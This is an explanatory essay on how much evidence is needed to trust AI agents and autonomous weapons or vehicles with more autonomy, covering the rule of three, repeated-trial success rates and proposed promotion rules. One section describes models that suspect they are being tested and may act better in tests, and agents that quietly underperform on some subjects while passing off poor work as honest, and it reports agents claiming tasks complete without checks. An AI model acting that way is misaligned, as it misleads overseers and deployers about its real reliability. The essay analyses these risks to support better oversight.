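Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). A Pentagon memo of November 30 sets October 1, 2027, as the target for the command to begin initial operations. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7.

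Creating the Autonomous Warfare Command requires legislation. An internal Pentagon memo suggests that the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission is to build affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Many of these could be remotely controlled drones that never select a target, so the command's growth won't necessarily mean more autonomous weapons.

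Under the 2023 directive, the command would still need outside approval for any autonomous weapon subject to senior review. Outside approval matters because a command that succeeds by fielding drones quickly has a reason to see testing as a delay. The reviewers could also delay approvals if they have too many weapons to review, since the directive requires the same few senior officials to review each new kind of weapon. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its existing autonomous warfare group for fiscal year 2027, up from an initial $225 million.

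CSIS wants the US to start experimenting with autonomous weapons in military exercises now and expand their autonomy step by step, because Russia is already learning from combat. Exercises would let the military find failures before anyone depends on the weapons in a war. The exercises would be more useful if a separate team tried to deceive the weapons with decoys, jamming and civilian vehicles, and if the military counted every attack a safety officer had to stop.

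## How much evidence a competence threshold needs

A weapons exercise, a batch of supervised prescriptions and 50,000 miles of test driving each produce a count of attempts and failures. Whoever sets a threshold has to decide how many attempts are enough. Simple arithmetic shows that a record with no failures is often much weaker evidence than it looks.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same unknown probability of failure, p, every time it acts, and each result is independent of the others. The probability of n attempts in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

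(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent makes n independent attempts with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that.

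If Doctronic's AI made no mistakes on the 250 patients in its first phase in Utah, and their cases were independent, the upper bound on its error rate would be 3/250, or 1.2%. An AI with that rate would make about 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals.

California's 50,000 test miles are even weaker evidence about deaths. With no deaths in that distance, the upper bound is 3 per 50,000 miles, or 6,000 per 100 million. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a car thousands of times more dangerous than a human driver could have the same record.

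One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Utah requires Legion Health's AI to have doctors' agreement on more than 98% of its first 250 requests. That allows four disagreements, so the true disagreement rate could still be over 3.5%.

A company can also weaken a threshold by retesting an agent that failed. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without a failure. If the company makes a trivial change after each failed test and retests the agent, it has about a 34% chance of passing at least one of five tests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes a standard reliability report for finance agents, therefore calls for companies to set the minimum results before the runs begin.

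### 275 million miles, and ways to need fewer

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the company would probably replace the software many times in that period.

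Companies can reduce this burden in four ways, each of which relies on an assumption.

Companies can count failures less severe than deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a company would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its software matches it. Those miles would be good evidence about injuries, but they would be evidence about deaths only if the ratio of deaths to injuries were roughly the same for the software as for human drivers. Software that avoids almost every minor collision but occasionally fails to see a stopped truck on a freeway would not meet that condition.

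A company can count near misses, such as hard braking or an action that an interlock blocked. If one near miss in 100 becomes an accident, the company can show an accident rate below one in 100,000 by showing a near-miss rate below one in 1,000. That takes 3,000 attempts without a near miss, instead of 300,000 without an accident. This works only if the company knows the ratio, the ratio stays the same, and the company records its near misses. The maker of the Therac-25 failed to record the blown fuses on its earlier machine.

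Simulation lets a company concentrate its testing on rare situations. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, 3,000 simulated encounters replace 30 million miles of driving. This works only if the car makes the same mistakes around a simulated bus as around a real one, and if someone thinks to simulate school buses.

A company can also use prior evidence, such as the record of an earlier version. If the old version handled 2,000 cases without a failure, and the company judges that record half as informative about the new version, it might count it as 1,000 cases. It would then need 2,000 new cases without a failure, instead of 3,000, to show a failure rate below 0.1%. The discount is a judgement, and a company that wants to launch soon has a reason to make it small.

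### From steps to whole tasks

Agents usually take many steps to finish a task, so an agent with a high success rate on each step can still have a low success rate on the whole task. If a task has 100 independent steps that must all go right, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes the task correctly about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To finish 99% of such tasks correctly, it would have to get about 99.99% of the steps right.

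The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes. An agent that repairs nine out of ten would have an effective failure rate of 0.1% per step and finish about 90% of the tasks. But agents are often bad at this. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Software checked the company's records at the end and failed any attempt that left a wrong, missing or extra change. Across 14 models, about 80% of failed attempts came mainly from trouble with tools. The agents didn't recover from an error message or a failed search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked.

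Tests of single steps still help show where an agent goes wrong, but a deployer deciding whether an agent may issue refunds should count how many refunds it handles correctly from start to finish.

### Success on every attempt

Language models can respond differently to the same request, so one success doesn't show that an agent will succeed again. Researchers therefore give an agent the same task several times. They use "pass@k" for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and "pass^k", or repeated-trial success, for the probability that all k succeed.

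The two measures can differ widely for the same agent. Suppose an agent succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts at a task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the standard way to estimate pass@k, which considers every possible group of k attempts. Of the 1,140 possible groups of three, only ten contain no success, so pass@3 is about 99%. All three attempts succeed in 455 of the groups, so pass^3 is about 40%.

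A programmer who can run an agent three times and keep the best result may care about the 99% figure. A customer waiting for a refund gets one attempt, and the shop handles thousands of similar requests, so the shop needs to know how consistently the agent gets them right.

Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, but succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of tasks. Kimi-K3, an open model, averaged 57.4%, about nine points behind Opus 5, but succeeded every time on only 17.6% of tasks, 30 points behind. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found a similar gap in coding, where many models solved two to three times as many tasks at least once in three attempts as they solved all three times.

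Opus 5's result is also better than it may look, because its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. A company could therefore let it handle the kinds of task it always gets right and send the rest to people. But 20 successes in a row are only modest evidence about any one task, since the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 14%.

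This concentration also affects how much evidence a test provides. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks, for 10,140 attempts per model, but attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. They allowed for this and reported a standard error of 1.91 percentage points for Opus 5, the same precision that about 610 independent attempts would give. Likewise, a shop that tests its agent on ten refund requests, 300 times each, can't treat the results as 3,000 independent attempts when it applies the rule of three.

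### Measuring more than the success rate

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded requests, changed data formats and faulty tools
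- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right
- safety, or how often it breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

Researchers defined 12 measures of reliability and applied them to 15 models released over about two years, using a general research benchmark and a simulated customer service desk. Each model attempted every task five times. The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency improved little.

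Nobody should set a threshold on their measure of consistency alone, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. For each task, the measure is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. In the customer service tests, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. They suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before promoting an agent from a sealed trial to real work, and raise those levels as its autonomy increases. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but it would be a poor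 replacement for that person.

The customer service results cover only 26 tasks, because the researchers dropped 24 others that contained errors. A language model judged the safety violations. The study is therefore stronger evidence for measuring these qualities separately than for any particular model's score.

### Time horizons at 50% and at higher reliability

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises their abilities as a time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to finish each of a large set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can safely run alone.

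METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. The horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and few businesses would let an agent act alone at that failure rate.

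METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter than its 50% horizons. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks one-fifth as long, or 5.4 hours. On the type of curve METR uses, each further cut to a fifth of the length multiplies the odds of success by four. The model would then succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take people about eight minutes or less.

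The eight-minute figure should not be treated as a measurement, because it comes from extending the curve far beyond the usual data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 50% horizons are uncertain too. For Claude Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

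A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. For granting permissions, a list of the tasks it always completed would be more useful than the horizon.

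### When the model or its tools change

A track record applies only to the model, instructions and tools that produced it. A newer model can do worse, though developers often assume it will do at least as well. In Li and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and the older GPT-5.4 in 65.4%. On car insurance tasks, the newer model scored 16 points lower. A company that had approved an insurance agent running on GPT-5.4 and then switched to GPT-6 Astra could have made its service worse.

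The company could rerun a fixed set of past cases on both versions. Comparing the results case by case is more informative than comparing averages, because the average can stay the same when ten cases improve and ten break. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a statistical test of this kind, based on how many tasks move between "succeeds every time" and "sometimes fails".

Changes to tools may matter less than changes to the model. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields, changed data formats and made tools fail at random, most models still performed well. But those changes were mild. A new tool that can send money or delete records adds actions that the agent's track record doesn't cover.

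### Work outside the tested conditions

An agent can also move into unfamiliar work without any change to its software. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of Li and colleagues' retail tasks but only 8.3% of their insurance tasks. Opus 5's results varied much less, but it still succeeded in 80.7% of retail tasks and only 50.0% of hotel booking tasks. All these tasks involved looking up records, applying a company's policy and making a change, so they might seem similar enough for one approval to cover them.

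Many of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested became less accurate even when someone only reworded a request without changing its meaning. A shop that tests its agent on tidy messages written by staff may therefore learn little about how the agent handles angry customers, spelling mistakes or translated complaints.

Conditions can also change after testing. A shop that tests an agent in March has no record of how it handles returns after Christmas. The safest response is to write down the operating conditions and have separate software send anything outside them to a person. This works well for amounts, products and dates, but less well for a new kind of complaint that nobody thought to list.

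### Agents that behave differently when tested

The rule of three assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as it will afterwards, but some models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

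A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently, and Anthropic tells its models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test. In Anthropic's audits, a different measure linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

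The effect could be large. For example, an agent might cause harm in 0.01% of cases when it suspects a test and in 1% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases and 5% of real ones, testers would measure a failure rate of about 0.05%, while customers would experience about 0.95%. Running more tests would make the testers' estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate customers experience.

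An agent could also do worse work on some kinds of task without disclosing it. Suppose a coding agent completes 90% of its ordinary tasks, but only 60% of equally difficult ones on a subject its training has made it wary of. A company that tested it only on ordinary tasks would expect 10 failures in every 100 tasks on that subject but get 40.

An agent that passes off poor work as an honest attempt would do more damage than one that openly refuses, because the deployer may rely on the poor work instead of giving the job to someone else. A good record on one kind of work may therefore not carry over to another, even if both need the same skills.

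The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release remains necessary but can't be the main form of control. It recommends more emphasis on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Real work at an early stage provides evidence that tests can't provide, because the customers and consequences are real. But an agent could behave well while people review everything it does and worse once they stop, so people have to keep reviewing its work at random after it is promoted.

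### Three proposed promotion rules

Several researchers have tried to turn such evidence into formal rules for promotion and demotion. Three proposals from 2026 start from different kinds of evidence:

| | Digital Apprentice | Assurance-conditioned authorisation | Soei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | How often people correct the agent's work | Whether the conditions behind earlier approval still hold | Whether independent checks support the agent's claims to have finished |
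| Promotion | Fewer corrections, plus a person's approval | New evidence, within a limit that a person sets | Meeting targets for each autonomy level |
| Demotion | Automatic, when corrections or unfamiliar cases increase | Automatic, when the evidence stops applying | Automatic, when a measure gets worse |
| What its designers tested | Quality of written advice, in a small pilot | Restriction and recovery in simulated trading | Record-keeping, on 45 real coding sessions |
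| Did they test promotion? | No | No | No |

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, treat each skill separately. An agent first watches people work, then drafts in isolation, then produces work that a person must approve, and finally acts alone. To move up, it must need fewer corrections in its latest batch than three batches earlier, and its correction rate must be below a fixed ceiling. If the company has an automated quality score, enough of the work must also pass that. A person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion needs no authorisation, which makes sense because an unnecessary demotion usually wastes some time, while an undeserved promotion can cause harm.

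Read literally, the rule would never promote a flawless agent, because an agent that needed no corrections three batches ago can't need fewer now. The rule can also be too generous. A 2% ceiling allows one correction in a batch of 50 items. An agent with a true correction rate of 5% would meet both conditions in about 22% of such batches, so it would probably qualify eventually. Larger batches would help, as would requiring several good batches in a row.

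Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped paying attention, and they recommend planting known mistakes to check. Their pilot didn't test any of this. It measured the quality of the system's answers, as scored by a second AI model, using 40 to 60 prompts in each comparison. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1 after the system learned an expert's methods, fell to 0.930 when the topic changed, and recovered when the system switched techniques. Weber and Taneja reported no confidence intervals.

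*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) deals with evidence that is still accurate but no longer relevant. Suppose a company approves a trading agent after testing it in calm markets. If prices start swinging wildly, the test results are still accurate, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. The paper's system records which permissions depend on which evidence and narrows them when an assumption fails. Each change also gets a new version number, so the system can reject an order that it approved under the old permissions but hasn't yet sent.

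Shajari built a prototype with a simulated broker and ran 48 scenario tests. When the market changed, the prototype cut the agent's maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and stopped it from trading live on its own. It restored these permissions when the market returned to its earlier state. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. The tests show that the prototype follows its rules in those scenarios, but not that the rules prevent losses or that it can safely widen an agent's permissions as the agent's competence grows. It also can't react to a change in a condition it wasn't set up to monitor.

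Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 real sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent between April and October 2026. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%) ended with no independent check, such as a test or a trial run, after the last edit. The agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, 186 of them with no check in between.

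Their proposed levels run from suggesting code to merging and releasing it unattended. To run several sessions that build on one another, an agent would need independent checks behind at least 95% of its claims of completion, compared with 42% in the sessions they studied. To release code unattended, it would also need signed records of where each change came from, and it would lose the permission automatically if its results got worse. The prototype currently detects that a check ran but not whether the code passed, so it would count a failed test as proof.

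All three sets of researchers could test their promotion rules more directly. They could simulate agents with known failure rates, run each agent through the rule many times, and count how often the rule promotes a dangerous agent or holds back a safe one.

### A worked threshold for a refund agent

An online shop can apply all of this without special software. Suppose it gets 10,000 requests a month for refunds of $50 or less, and staff currently check every decision its agent makes before any money moves. The shop wants to know when the agent can issue these refunds alone. It might write this rule:

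| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Action class | Refunds of up to $50, to the card that paid, on orders delivered in the past 30 days |
| Tolerable loss | $500 a month from wrong refunds |
| Evidence for promotion | 6,300 reviewed requests with no more than two wrong refunds, plus a manager's approval |
| Review after promotion | A random 50% of decisions in the first month, then 10% |
| Demotion | Automatic, at the fourth wrong refund in any batch of 1,000 reviewed decisions |
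| Interlocks | The payment service enforces the $50 limit, the original card, one refund per item, a one-day delay and a daily total of $8,000 |

A wrong refund here means paying someone who isn't entitled to the money, or paying too much. If each one costs the full $50, the shop can afford ten a month, which is 0.1% of 10,000 requests.

By the rule of three, 3,000 requests without a wrong refund would be enough to show a rate below 0.1%. But this is a harsh test, because one unlucky mistake fails a good agent. The shop gets the same protection against a bad agent by checking 6,300 requests and allowing two mistakes:

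| Agent's true rate of wrong refunds | Chance of passing with 3,000 requests and none wrong | Chance of passing with 6,300 requests and at most two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% |

The larger sample takes about 19 days to collect. At two minutes a request, it takes 210 hours of staff time, though the shop is already spending that time on checking. The shop has to choose between the two tests before it sees any results.

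The reviewers have to be good enough to find the mistakes. The shop can measure this by planting requests it knows are fraudulent. If the reviewers catch 80% of those, the real upper bound is 0.125% instead of 0.1%. If they were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, it would be about 0.74%.

Wrongly refused refunds need their own threshold, because the customer can complain and the shop can still pay. Combining the two kinds of mistake would be misleading. In Li and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 failed 19.3% of retail attempts, but a wrong change to the records was the main fault in only 2.0% of its failures across all industries. If that share holds in retail, the agent would make such a change in about 0.4% of attempts, or about 24 times in 6,300 requests, and would clearly fail the test. Real requests may be easier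 than a benchmark's, so the shop would still have to run its own trial.

After promotion, the random reviews show whether the agent is getting worse. Suppose a new kind of fraud raises the rate of wrong refunds to 1%. If staff review half the decisions, they would find the fourth mistake after about 800 refunds, or two and a half days. By then the agent would have approved about eight wrong refunds, worth up to $400 in total. If staff review a tenth, finding the fourth mistake would take about 12 days and the wrong refunds would cost up to $2,000, so the shop checks more at first. An agent that stays at 0.1% would have about a 2% chance of being demoted unnecessarily in each batch of 1,000.

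A demoted agent goes back to having every decision checked, and it needs a new sample and a manager's approval to be promoted again. The shop should also return to full checking when it changes the model, the tools or the refund policy. If the shop first reruns its old cases and finds no new mistakes, it might count part of the earlier record towards the next 6,300.

The interlocks protect against failures that the statistics don't account for. If someone discovers a message that always gets a refund and posts it online, the requests are no longer independent and the 0.1% figure no longer applies. If a quarter of all requests became fraudulent, the 10% sample would include about eight of them a day. Staff would find the fourth within about half a day, and the one-day delay would let them cancel the payments. Even if they missed the fraud, the agent could pay out no more than $8,000 in a day.

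The shop should also measure how often its staff wrongly approve requests when they work without the agent. If the rate is 0.5%, the shop already loses up to $2,500 a month and may be holding the agent to a standard five times stricter than the one its staff meet. To show that the agent matches the staff, the shop would need only 1,260 reviewed requests with at most two wrong, which it would collect in about four days.
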